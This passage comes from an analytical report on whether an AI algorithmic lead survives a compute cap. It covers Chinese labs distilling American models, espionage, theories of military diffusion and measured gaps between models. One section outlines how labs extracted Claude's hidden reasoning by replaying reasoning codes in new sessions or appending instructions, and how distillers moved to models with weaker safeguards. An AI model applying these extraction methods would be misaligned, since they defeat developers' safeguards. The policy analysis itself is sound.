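| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

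Either Alibaba's campaign grew several-fold after the letter to the senators, or Anthropic had missed most of it. In the second case, the channel would be harder to close, because a company can't block traffic it hasn't recognised.

The number of exchanges is hard to interpret without knowing their length. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which would be roughly 7,700 per exchange. At that length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total more than a trillion tokens. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion.

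The most valuable part of an answer is the reasoning that leads to it, which American developers now hide or summarise. Anthropic describes how Moonshot and DeepSeek got round this. With each answer, Claude returns a short code that refers to its hidden reasoning, so that it can continue from that reasoning in the customer's next request. The two laboratories saved the code, opened a new session, and got Claude to turn the code back into the full text. More simply, Alibaba added an instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer.

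Chinese laboratories obtained more than training data from American models. Alibaba used Claude to help with research on model design and to help build reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that score a model's attempts automatically. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept exchanges to train on. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, so a laboratory may obtain an American model's answers without contacting the American company.

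#### How far to trust the disclosures

Anthropic sells the models in question and campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in making distillation look important. Other American companies have reported the same practice. Just Security notes that OpenAI told the House committee on China about DeepSeek's efforts to get around its access restrictions, and that Google found similar attempts against Gemini. The US agencies' September advisory names six firms and describes distillation as the core of those firms' development strategy. But the agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' own data, which would make their account less independent.

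The best corroboration comes from Chinese documents. For *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other records, and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. According to unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026), China's commerce ministry said in July 2026 that the American allegations had no basis in fact or law. When American officials raised distillation at meetings that month, Chinese regulators called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who regards the accusations as an attempt to hold China back.

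Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Chinese laboratories' gains from distillation are very uneven and that most distillation just uses a strong model to clean up existing data. Chan also thinks distillation can't fully explain Chinese progress.

China's commerce ministry also said in its July statement that American companies distil Chinese models. Nvidia did so openly with R1, whose licence permits it.

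### What the countermeasures have achieved

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data that distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same range. One new safeguard, which Anthropic calls preserved thinking, stops new accounts from editing the conversation that comes before Claude's hidden reasoning. Such edits are a common way to get Claude to reveal that reasoning.

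OpenAI followed in November. Its researchers ran automated attacks that tried to recover the reasoning a model had produced for an earlier request. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, the attacks succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

Both companies were measuring their own defences, but people in China's technology industry have also noticed a change. According to unwire.hk, a researcher at a large Chinese technology firm told the news site 36Kr that data his team once got in one attempt might now take ten attempts. That would fit a 90% cut, the low end of Anthropic's range. Another person in the Chinese data business thought the measures might hurt Chinese developers more than the chip restrictions do.

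The channel has narrowed but not closed. If Alibaba were still sending as many requests as it did from May to July, and the exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, a 99% cut would leave it nearly 12 billion tokens in three months. That is about three times what it took to distil R1, though the tokens would be less useful if they contained little reasoning. But ChinaTalk describes research in which one model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved dramatically.

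Coding ability is even harder to protect. A developer who uses Claude to write software necessarily sees the files it edits and the tests it runs, because much of that happens on the developer's own machine. A rival can record these actions, run the finished code to check it, and train on whatever works, all without the hidden reasoning.

A copier blocked by one company can also turn to another. Anthropic found that Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable because its safeguards were too strong. Zhipu's employees moved to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American laboratory's best model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. Stopping this kind of copying would require every company selling a comparable model to defend it about equally well. Withholding the model is the only defence with no known failure so far. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against its Mythos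 models, which it doesn't offer to the general public.

### Buying the same training data later

Developers buy a growing share of their training material from outside suppliers, which pay experts to write problems and build reinforcement learning environments. Leading laboratories pay a premium to get the newest material first. ChinaTalk reports that suppliers often sell the same material more widely months later, at a much lower price. A laboratory that waits can avoid the premium and the work of finding out which kinds of data are useful.

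No law prohibits most of these sales. A leading laboratory could pay for exclusive rights, and a government could restrict exports of valuable datasets, as it does with chips. But suppliers would lose customers, and many of the people who write the problems work for whoever pays best. A Chinese social media user cited by unwire.hk said that many Chinese mathematics PhDs and competition winners sell their work to American data companies because those companies pay more than Chinese ones. In that market, expertise goes from China to the United States, and some of the resulting datasets later come back.

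### Theft of secrets and weights

Espionage can transfer anything the other channels can, and the victim may not find out. A thief needs an insider at the company or access to its computers, and can then copy the material in hours or days. Mahmood told the House committee in April 2026 that old-fashioned economic espionage would continue alongside newer methods such as distillation, and that in extreme cases it would involve China's security services.

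The clearest court case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied confidential files while secretly working with companies in China. US prosecutors charged him in 2024, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The files concerned Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them. Under a hardware freeze, such knowledge would help a state get more out of the chips it already had.

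The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took details from employees' discussions of their work, but did not reach the systems that hold its models. Also in 2023, the weights of Meta's first Llama model appeared on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Neither case involved a rival state taking the weights of a leading closed model, though such a theft might stay secret.

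File size wouldn't be much of an obstacle to stealing a model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter, and Anthropic reports that criminals using Claude took more than a terabyte from a single technology provider. A developer can reduce the risk of theft by limiting how many people and machines can access the weights, but this slows its own researchers.

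### Why a cap gives laboratories reason to be secretive

Today, a laboratory that publishes a good method loses an advantage but can still outspend its competitors on chips. With hardware frozen, it can't, so a method its rival doesn't have becomes more valuable to it. If algorithmic efficiency doubles each year (g = 2), a state that stretched its algorithmic lead from six months to a year would raise its advantage per chip from 1.4-fold to twofold.

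How much each side gains from hiding its methods depends on the type of cap. If both sides train at a common per-run ceiling, the gap between their best models comes mainly from their methods, so both have strong reasons for secrecy. Under a stock freeze at 9 to 1, the larger side would keep most of its advantage even if all its methods leaked. The smaller side would gain more from hiding a breakthrough, because better methods are its only legal way to narrow the ratio of effective compute. China is currently the smaller side, and its laboratories publish more of their methods and weights than their rivals do, but a freeze could give them the stronger motive for secrecy.

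A cap might also unintentionally curtail distillation, which depends on a steady supply of better models to copy. ChinaTalk argues that if American laboratories held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months' worth of new models to learn from. Training on the copied model's answers also takes compute, and under a stock freeze the copier would have to take those chips from other work.

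### Signs of closing in both countries

Secrecy has increased even without a cap. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months, and in July that OpenAI had restricted which staff could discuss sensitive projects. Meta began to move towards keeping its best models closed, a year after its chief executive had called open models the path forward. It later said it would eventually release open versions.

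According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House told federal agencies in April 2026 that mostly China-based actors were copying American models. A House committee unanimously approved a bill against the practice. MacCarthy describes a de facto licensing system in which American officials use export controls to decide which new models the public can use and which are limited to approved users. He adds that US authorities are moving towards barring government agencies and companies from using Chinese models, which would also block the flow from China to the United States.

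There are similar signs in China. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear they would give away secrets. By April 2026 Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases, and in May Anthropic's *2028* (2026) claimed that Chinese laboratories now seemed to be keeping their best models proprietary. In July MacCarthy wrote that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. Chinese authorities had also told people to uninstall Anthropic's software on security grounds, after previously tolerating its use through foreign intermediaries.

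It's hard to know what these signs imply about a cap. American export controls have worked as a partial cap on one side since 2022, and Chinese laboratories became more open during much of that time. After DeepSeek released R1, Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Publishing weights suited companies that were behind and short of chips, since customers abroad could run the models on their own hardware. Companies would still have that motive under a freeze on the stock of compute. Alibaba's change of direction suggests the motive may weaken as a laboratory approaches the frontier and has more to lose by publishing.

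### Why secrecy might not hold

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that a closed approach gives only temporary protection and that OpenAI's closed approach had not stopped others from catching up. The release of o1 supports his view, because OpenAI hid the model's method and reasoning, but competitors learned that the approach worked as soon as they could use the product. Labs earn their income from such products, so they can't hide what their models do without giving up much of their revenue.

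Secrets are also kept only as well as the least careful laboratory keeps them. Several American companies make models worth copying, their staff move between them, and a method that one company guards may be known at three others within a year. Governments have limited power to punish foreign copiers. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that Washington's plan will worry Chinese laboratories much. Some Chinese and American researchers will also find the same improvements independently, because they read the same earlier papers and face the same shortage of chips under a freeze.

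These arguments apply most strongly to companies with customers, and less to a government programme that merged the leading laboratories, sold nothing and restricted its researchers' travel. Such a programme would end distillation, and the rival would have to rely mainly on espionage and independent discovery to find out what the programme had achieved. Governments under a stock freeze might merge their laboratories anyway, to pool their chips.

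Researchers in a secret merged programme could still read whatever foreign laboratories published, but they would lose the competition and movement of staff through which American laboratories now learn from one another. If both governments kept their research secret, the side with fewer chips would lose more, since it can run fewer experiments to rediscover what it used to copy. That would help the larger side lead in methods, adding to the hardware advantage the freeze had already given it.

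## Why rivals often cannot use an innovation they have seen

During the Cold War, John Walker's spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers. Soviet factories still couldn't make them, because the work needed milling machines more accurate than any the Soviets had. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) use this example to argue that stolen knowledge is often useless to the thief. The case for erosion assumes instead that a state can use whatever it learns about its rival's methods. Theories about how weapons and technologies spread disagree on how often that is true, so they lead to different forecasts for a cap on compute.

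### Money and organization

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), argues that a state can adopt a military innovation only if it has the money to buy or build the technology and its armed forces can change how they recruit, train and operate. He calls the first requirement financial intensity, which is high when each unit is expensive and civilian industry makes nothing similar. The second is organizational capital, and a military has more of it if it spends on experiments, defines its main task broadly and hasn't grown rigid with age.

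Aircraft carriers are very expensive, and a navy that had trained for gun battles between ships had to learn to fight with aircraft. Nuclear weapons are also very expensive, but an air force that already had bombers could add them without changing nearly as much. The theory therefore predicts that nuclear weapons will spread to more states than carrier fleets. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, while only the United States operates more than a handful of large carriers. A state that can't adopt an innovation may still counter it, find allies or move towards neutrality, as Horowitz notes in his earlier dissertation.

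An algorithm costs almost nothing to copy, so its financial intensity comes from the compute needed to run it. A state could normally buy more chips, but a cap prevents this. Under a per-run ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, both the United States and China could easily afford the largest legal run, so cost would hardly be a barrier. The theory then predicts that the better-organized side would lead. Under a freeze on compute stocks at 9 to 1, methods that need little compute would still spread to both sides. But if a method paid off only in runs larger than the smaller side could manage, that side could not benefit from it, just as most states know about aircraft carriers but cannot afford them.

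It is harder to say which side has more organizational capital, because scholars disagree about how to measure it. In his study of suicide bombing, Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups, reasoning that older groups resist change. Gilli and Gilli argue in H-Diplo/ISSF that size is a better measure. DeepSeek, founded in 2023 with a small staff, counts as flexible by either measure. A government programme that merged a country's laboratories under a freeze would be new but very large, so it would count as flexible by age but not by size.

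### The advantage of coming second

The economist Alexander Gerschenkron argued that countries that industrialized late had an advantage because they could borrow technology others had paid to develop. The military version of this argument is that an imitator saves the cost of research, avoids the leader's dead ends, and can spend the savings on improving the design. Japan did this with warships. In 1905 its navy consisted mostly of British-built ships, and by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

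If this applies to AI, an algorithmic lead would shrink under a cap, because the follower could learn from the leader's successes which approaches to use its chips on. That information would be more valuable with hardware frozen, since the follower could free up chips only by skipping experiments.

Gilli and Gilli accept that latecomers had this advantage before the First World War but argue that they have since lost most of it. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. Each part can interfere with others, so the builder has to solve many small problems that blueprints don't record. An imitator therefore needs what economists call absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, skilled workers and experience that let it use other people's knowledge. The table compares their two historical cases.

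| | Germany copying the British battleship *Dreadnought* | China copying the American F-22 stealth fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the copier's economy | 88% (1890–1916) | 3,092% (1991–2017) |
| Growth of its military spending | doubled | about tenfold |
| Access to the rival's knowledge | limited, and partly ignored | about 50 terabytes of stolen data, a crashed F-117 stealth aircraft, and aircraft and engines bought abroad |
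| Result | a match in three to five years | still inferior after about twenty years |

Germany caught up with British battleships quickly, while China was slower to match the American F-22 despite having almost every advantage. German yards kept developing obsolete designs until late 1905, two years after the navy had learned of the British idea. Yet at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the German fleet was about as accurate as the British, hitting with 2.3% of its shots compared with 2.45%. China spent about $22 billion on military aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015, and one of the engines meant for its J-20 fighter exploded in a ground test in 2015. Copying didn't save China much money. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20 and about $143 million for each F-22. They call this a saving of 14 to 20%, but those estimates work out to 16 to 30%.

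Two cases can't settle the question, and these two differ in more than their dates. The political scientist Robert Farley objected that *Dreadnought* mainly combined existing technologies, while the F-22 did not. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). If Farley is right, Germany's speed in matching *Dreadnought* may have depended more on the kind of innovation than on the period. The F-22 study also ends in early 2019, about a year after the J-20 entered service. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, that imitation had become much harder but not impossible.

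### Whether an algorithm is more like a battleship or a stealth fighter

Much of what protects the F-22 from being copied does not protect an algorithm. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can ruin an aircraft's stealth, so a thief with perfect drawings still has to learn to manufacture to that standard. But a copied computer file is identical to the original, so a state that steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only suitable chips to run it.

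The skills needed for AI are also less specialized than those needed for modern fighters. Car makers could move into aircraft during the First World War because both industries used the same tools and workers, and Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting. Makers of modern fighters get little such help from civilian industry. AI looks more like the earlier period, because the same chips, software and mathematics can train a chatbot or a video recommender. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that used machine learning to trade shares.

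Many algorithmic advances resemble *Dreadnought* by Farley's test, too. The Transformer combined attention, layer normalization and other parts that researchers had already published. Its inventors saw that the combination would work without recurrence or convolution, and anyone could learn this by reading the paper.

Even if AI resembles the battleship, a rival would have to copy faster than Germany did to preserve parity. Germany took three to five years, which was quick for a warship. If algorithmic efficiency doubled each year (g = 2), an algorithmic lead of that length would multiply the leader's effective compute per chip by 8 to 32. The growing gap would threaten parity under the cap long before the rival caught up.

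Gilli and Gilli do expect AI to be hard to copy in one respect. They argue that states will have to master many disciplines, through trial and error, before they can build AI into their weapons. If they are right, two states with equally good models might remain unequal in military strength for many years, because a cap on compute would not equalize their experience in using the models.

### Knowledge that people have to build again

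Some knowledge is hard to copy because nobody has written it down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into documents or computer files, from tacit knowledge, which people carry in their heads and hands. In a newspaper article, they compare tacit knowledge to riding a bicycle, which few people could teach with a list of instructions. A rival that can't hire people with the tacit knowledge it needs must develop that knowledge again through practice.

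Even with detailed designs, some states took years to build nuclear weapons. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a description and diagram of the American plutonium bomb. Although Stalin gave the project top priority, Soviet scientists took four years to build a near-copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Yuli Khariton, who led Soviet bomb design, asked for 70 people and needed many times that number, as MacKenzie relates in *Knowing Machines* (1996). Britain took five years, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Pakistan reportedly received a tested Chinese design and still needed several years to master it.

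A lack of tacit knowledge wasn't the only reason these projects took years. The Soviet Union had to build a whole atomic industry in a country ruined by war, and Britain was short of money and staff. The first bombs that later nuclear states tested also seem to have worked, which suggests that the missing know-how was recoverable. The cases show that most of the work remains even with a good description, but not how much of the delay came from a lack of experienced people.

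Training a large model involves the same kind of judgment. A small experiment doesn't show everything that will happen in a run across thousands of chips, just as bomb designers' computer programs could not fully predict an explosion. The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed thought a prediction was pretty good if it came within 25% of the measured yield. They said a new colleague took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully.

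AI researchers can probably acquire their skills faster than bomb designers did. Bomb designers had few tests to learn from, because each was expensive and destroyed the instruments closest to it. A laboratory can run many small training experiments, record everything that happens and repeat the ones that fail. Nobody has decades of experience with very large language models either, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 only in 2020. If both states have practised teams, tacit knowledge should delay a copier by months rather than years. A state with no such team would need much longer, even if it had the code.

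A cap could also destroy tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if states stopped designing nuclear weapons and trained no new designers, the weapons would be partly "uninvented", and later designers would have to rediscover much of what their predecessors knew. The United States had a smaller version of this problem when it tried to remake Fogbank, a warhead material. According to Gilli and Gilli, it had kept few records, almost all the experts had left, and the work took ten years and over $90 million.

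Under the MIRI draft, nobody could legally practise training runs above 10^24 FLOP. After several years, teams on both sides would have lost some of the skill needed for a run a hundred times larger, and a state that broke the treaty might spend its first months relearning it. The loss would be smaller than with Fogbank, because old code and training logs would survive. Under a stock freeze, only the side with more compute could keep practising at the largest scale, so it would keep an advantage there that the other side could not gain from documents.

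### How Chinese laboratories have done

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 four months after OpenAI previewed o1, which is strong evidence that AI algorithms are easier to copy than stealth fighters. Epoch AI guesses that R1 took only about a tenth of o1's training compute. Chinese developers evidently had the expertise to act on a hint about what worked, though they may also have had help from American models' outputs.

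MiniMax's and Z.ai's spending gives a rough measure of the latecomer's advantage. For each dollar of compute that OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024, it spent about $9.40 on other research and development. The published shares for MiniMax and Z.ai imply about $3.40 and $7.10. Under the optimistic version of Gerschenkron's theory, both companies could have skipped nearly all of this other spending. Relative to OpenAI, MiniMax seems to have avoided perhaps two-thirds of it, and Z.ai only a quarter. The comparison overstates the savings from copying if OpenAI's extra spending went on products or long-term research that the smaller companies never attempted.

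A laboratory that copies an innovation also needs compute to use it. Epoch AI reports that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A Qwen model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters, close to the 37 billion that R1 uses at a time, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that this kind of training, called distillation, shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but does not close it. Even a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release would need about three months to train a model with it.

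Experience with particular hardware matters as well. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, but could not complete a successful run even with Huawei's engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek's staff already knew their own methods, so the difficulty was making them work on unfamiliar chips. A freeze that stopped China from importing Nvidia chips, or from replacing worn-out ones, would make experience with other hardware more important.

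DeepSeek is also an example that outsiders noticed because it succeeded. The start-up 01.AI could read the same papers, but it stopped pursuing the largest models in early 2025, largely because of the cost. The gap in training compute between GPT-5 and Grok 4 suggests that organization matters too, since both developers are American and well supplied with chips.

Adoption-capacity theory fits this record best. Several Chinese laboratories can use new methods within months, and those with more compute can use more of them. The United States and China can therefore mostly use what they learn from each other. Under a per-run ceiling, an algorithmic lead should erode quickly unless the leader keeps its method secret. Under a stock freeze, the lead should shrink towards the ratio of the two sides' chip stocks, except for methods that only the larger side has enough compute to run. However, Chinese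 laboratories built their capacity to absorb new methods on ever larger runs, so that capacity might grow more slowly under a cap.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it through an economy

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which eventually change most industries. He argues that a state gains economic power from such a technology by spreading it widely, and that this depends on training many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to local needs. He thinks people pay too much attention to who invents first or who copies fastest.

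Germany led in important parts of the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and standardized parts through its factories. Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of memory chips in the 1980s but didn't overtake the United States, which trained more software engineers and spread computing further through its economy.

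If Ding is right, a lead of a few months in algorithms would do little to change the long-run economic balance under a compute cap. Even if two states had identical models, one could grow faster because more of its firms knew how to use them. But his cases unfolded over decades, so they offer less reassurance about a sudden military advantage. Ding and Allan Dafoe have argued elsewhere that electricity changed warfare slowly and through many applications. If AI did the same, a sudden advantage would be less likely.

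Part of Ding's theory doesn't carry over to a frozen stock of chips. A factory owner who wanted an electric motor could order one, and manufacturers would build more. Under the freeze, every new use of AI takes chips from another, so a country with many skilled engineers might lack the compute to put their ideas to work. Better algorithms would loosen this limit by letting each chip serve more users. The theory therefore implies that methods that reduce the compute needed to run models matter more than methods that push the frontier. A state whose economy was better at using AI might also benefit more from the same algorithmic gain.

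Observers disagree about which state that would be. Ding argued in 2023 that China was much better at producing innovations than at spreading them through its economy. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* worries that the US government could be the slower adopter. American companies may make the breakthroughs, but procurement rules, budgets and relations with Congress could slow the government's use of them, while China might reach them later but adopt them faster. In that case an American lead in algorithms could end before the Pentagon had made much use of it.

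## How long an algorithmic lead lasts and what it is worth

Chinese laboratories usually need only months to start using an American method. Under a cap, the value of that lead depends on how much more the leader gets from each chip in the meantime.

### What a head start is worth in chips

Suppose one side uses every advance L years before the other. Measure time t in years from signing day. By then the leader's methods have become g^t times as efficient, while its rival has the methods the leader was using L years earlier, which are g^(t−L) times as efficient. Dividing the two gives an advantage of g^L per chip, so with a compute ratio of r,

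E₁/E₂ = r × g^L

The table works this out for stocks of 9 and 1. In the last column the smaller side has the lead in methods.

| Lead in methods | g | Advantage per chip | Effective ratio if the larger side leads | Effective ratio if the smaller side leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 1.3 | 12 to 1 | 6.8 to 1 |
| 3 months | 10 | 1.8 | 16 to 1 | 5.1 to 1 |
| 7 months | 3 | 1.9 | 17 to 1 | 4.7 to 1 |
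| 7 months | 10 | 3.8 | 34 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 12 months | 3 | 3 | 27 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 12 months | 10 | 10 | 90 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |

Under a per-run ceiling, both sides can use the same amount of compute for a run (r = 1), so the leader's only advantage is how much more it gets from each chip. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every year (g = 2), which is a more likely pace in the first years of a stock freeze, a seven-month lead would be worth a factor of 1.5 in effective compute.

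The difference a user would notice is smaller than these numbers. If the length of the tasks a model can do scales with effective compute to the power 0.45, as Whitfill and his co-authors estimated, a 1.9-fold advantage lets the leader's model do tasks about a third longer than its rival's model can. A 3.8-fold advantage lets it do tasks 1.8 times as long.

The formula no longer contains the time t, so as long as g and L stay the same, the ratio is the same after ten years as after one. The lead doesn't compound, because the leader never gets more than L years ahead, and it doesn't vanish, because by the time the rival has adopted one advance, the leader is using the next. A constant lag shifts the balance once, so the arguments that the lead widens or erodes are both overstated. For the lead to grow, L would have to grow.

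If a freeze slows algorithmic progress, a lead of the same number of months becomes worth less. One forecast assumes that frozen experiment compute is the only input to research. In that forecast, a seven-month lead is worth a factor of 1.9 on signing day, 1.4 a year later and 1.1 after five years.

Real advances also come in jumps. Suppose one discovery a year triples efficiency and the rival takes seven months to copy it. The leader has a threefold advantage for seven months and none for the next five. Its geometric mean advantage over the year is still 1.9-fold, but a government that feared a sudden attack would worry about the threefold peak.

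A side with one-ninth of its rival's compute matches its rival only when g^L reaches 9. At g = 3, that takes a private lead of two years, the same time the side would need to make up for its missing chips if methods were shared. The larger side would have to go without its rival's new methods for those two years. The longest gap Epoch AI has found between the two countries' models, in either direction, is 14 months, with the United States ahead.

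### How far apart the models are

Several groups have measured the gap between Chinese and American models, but none of them measures L directly.

Epoch AI's average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models comes from an index that combines many tests into one score. The gap moves in jumps. Four Chinese models released between July and December 2025 all scored about 145 on the index, while the best American score rose from about 147 to 154. One strong Chinese release could then have closed much of the gap at once.

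Open-weight models offer another way to measure the lead, since many of the best ones are Chinese. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares them with closed models on hacking. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks to break into. Taking over one of the networks requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as American models from February 2026, but on the networks it matched one from November 2025. AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has fewer networks than tasks.

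The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the same model on hacking, software, science and mathematics in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI lists its own comparisons in *Open-weight models*.

| Comparison | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, Epoch AI's index | average since 2023 | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| Open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI's index | October 2025 | 3 months |
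| Open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI's index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, AISI's hacking tests | most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, AISI's hacking tests | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 and American models, all CAISI's tests | June 2026 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 and American models, CAISI's hacking tests | June 2026 | 4 months |
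| Open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI's hacking index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek gave a similar estimate, saying its V4 model was about three to six months behind.

AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the big jump in hacking ability that two American models had made in April 2026. By mid-2026, no open-weight model had done so. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in joint tests by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3, a larger model from Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the best American models.

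All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty would rather know how long its rival will take to reach the present frontier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind by the first measure, but that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview about 8.6 to 11 months after Anthropic announced it in April. The two lags would be equal if both countries' scores were rising at the same rate, but Anthropic's were rising by 25 points a year and Moonshot's by about 14.

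The forward estimate is less reliable because scaling01 converted Mythos's score from Anthropic's index and used preliminary results for Kimi K3. The gap also depends on the test. Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on Artificial Analysis's index, which leans towards agent tasks and short coding problems.

### Why a seven-month gap is not a seven-month lead in methods

The measured gap includes the effect of having fewer chips. To separate the two, let both sides' compute grow by a factor of c a year, and let T be the time the smaller side needs to reach the larger side's present effective compute. Its chips and methods together improve by (g × c)^T in that time, which has to make up for both the shortage of chips and the age of its methods. So (g × c)^T = r × g^L, and

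T = (ln r + L × ln g) / ln(g × c)

Under a freeze, c is 1, and T is the delay from chips plus L. While compute is growing, a lag in methods adds less than its full length to the gap, because the follower's growing stock of chips makes up for part of the lag.

The next table sets T to seven months and uses the growth rates from *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, fivefold a year for compute and 2.8-fold for algorithms. The ratios of 3.5, 9 and 16 come from Parrack and the Institute for Progress. The ratio of 7 comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which reports, based on customs records, that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

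| Compute ratio r | Delay from chips alone | What a seven-month gap implies about Chinese methods |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 6 months | 3 months behind |
| 7 | 9 months | 5 months ahead |
| 9 | 10 months | 8 months ahead |
| 16 | 13 months | 14 months ahead |

It's hard to believe that Chinese methods are 14 months ahead. More probably, Chinese laboratories make up for missing chips in some other way, such as training on American models' answers, or put a larger share of their chips into their best models. But the table does show that we can't find L by subtraction, because the seven-month gap can imply either a Chinese lag or a Chinese lead, depending on the estimate of r.

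The measured gap may also be too short, because it starts on the day a model is released. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Fable 5, a public model with nearly the same estimated score, came out in June. Starting the comparison in June leaves out more than three months when Anthropic could use that level of ability and outsiders couldn't. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for such delays. With a gap of nine months, the ratio of 7 would imply that the two countries' methods were about equally good, and the ratio of 3.5 would imply that China's were eight or nine months behind.

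Public tests may make trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can train on material that resembles those tests, intentionally or not. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public with private tests and found that the public ones understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Some of that discrepancy could come from the companies that host open-weight models, since a badly configured copy scores worse. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and still found a similar pattern. The model was 14 points behind Mythos Preview on a well-known public coding test and 38 points behind on one that CAISI had kept private. Part of that difference arises because scores on the public test were already near the maximum, which leaves less room for a gap.

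Models with equal scores can also need different amounts of compute. scaling01 argues that Chinese models need more compute to reach the same result, which would matter a great deal under a stock freeze. But AISI found that a long hacking attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Those are list prices, though, and Anthropic's may include a larger profit margin.

The history of single methods is better evidence about L. DeepSeek followed o1 within four months. RoseTTAFold followed AlphaFold 2 within seven months but was less accurate, scoring about 80% on a standard measure compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. Since training a model with a new method takes about three months, three to seven months seems a fair guess for L when a rival can see the method at work. A lead of that length is worth a factor of 1.3 to 1.9 at g = 3, and 1.2 to 1.5 at g = 2. Any months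 the leader spends using the method privately before anyone else sees it add to L.

### How much distillation has closed the gap

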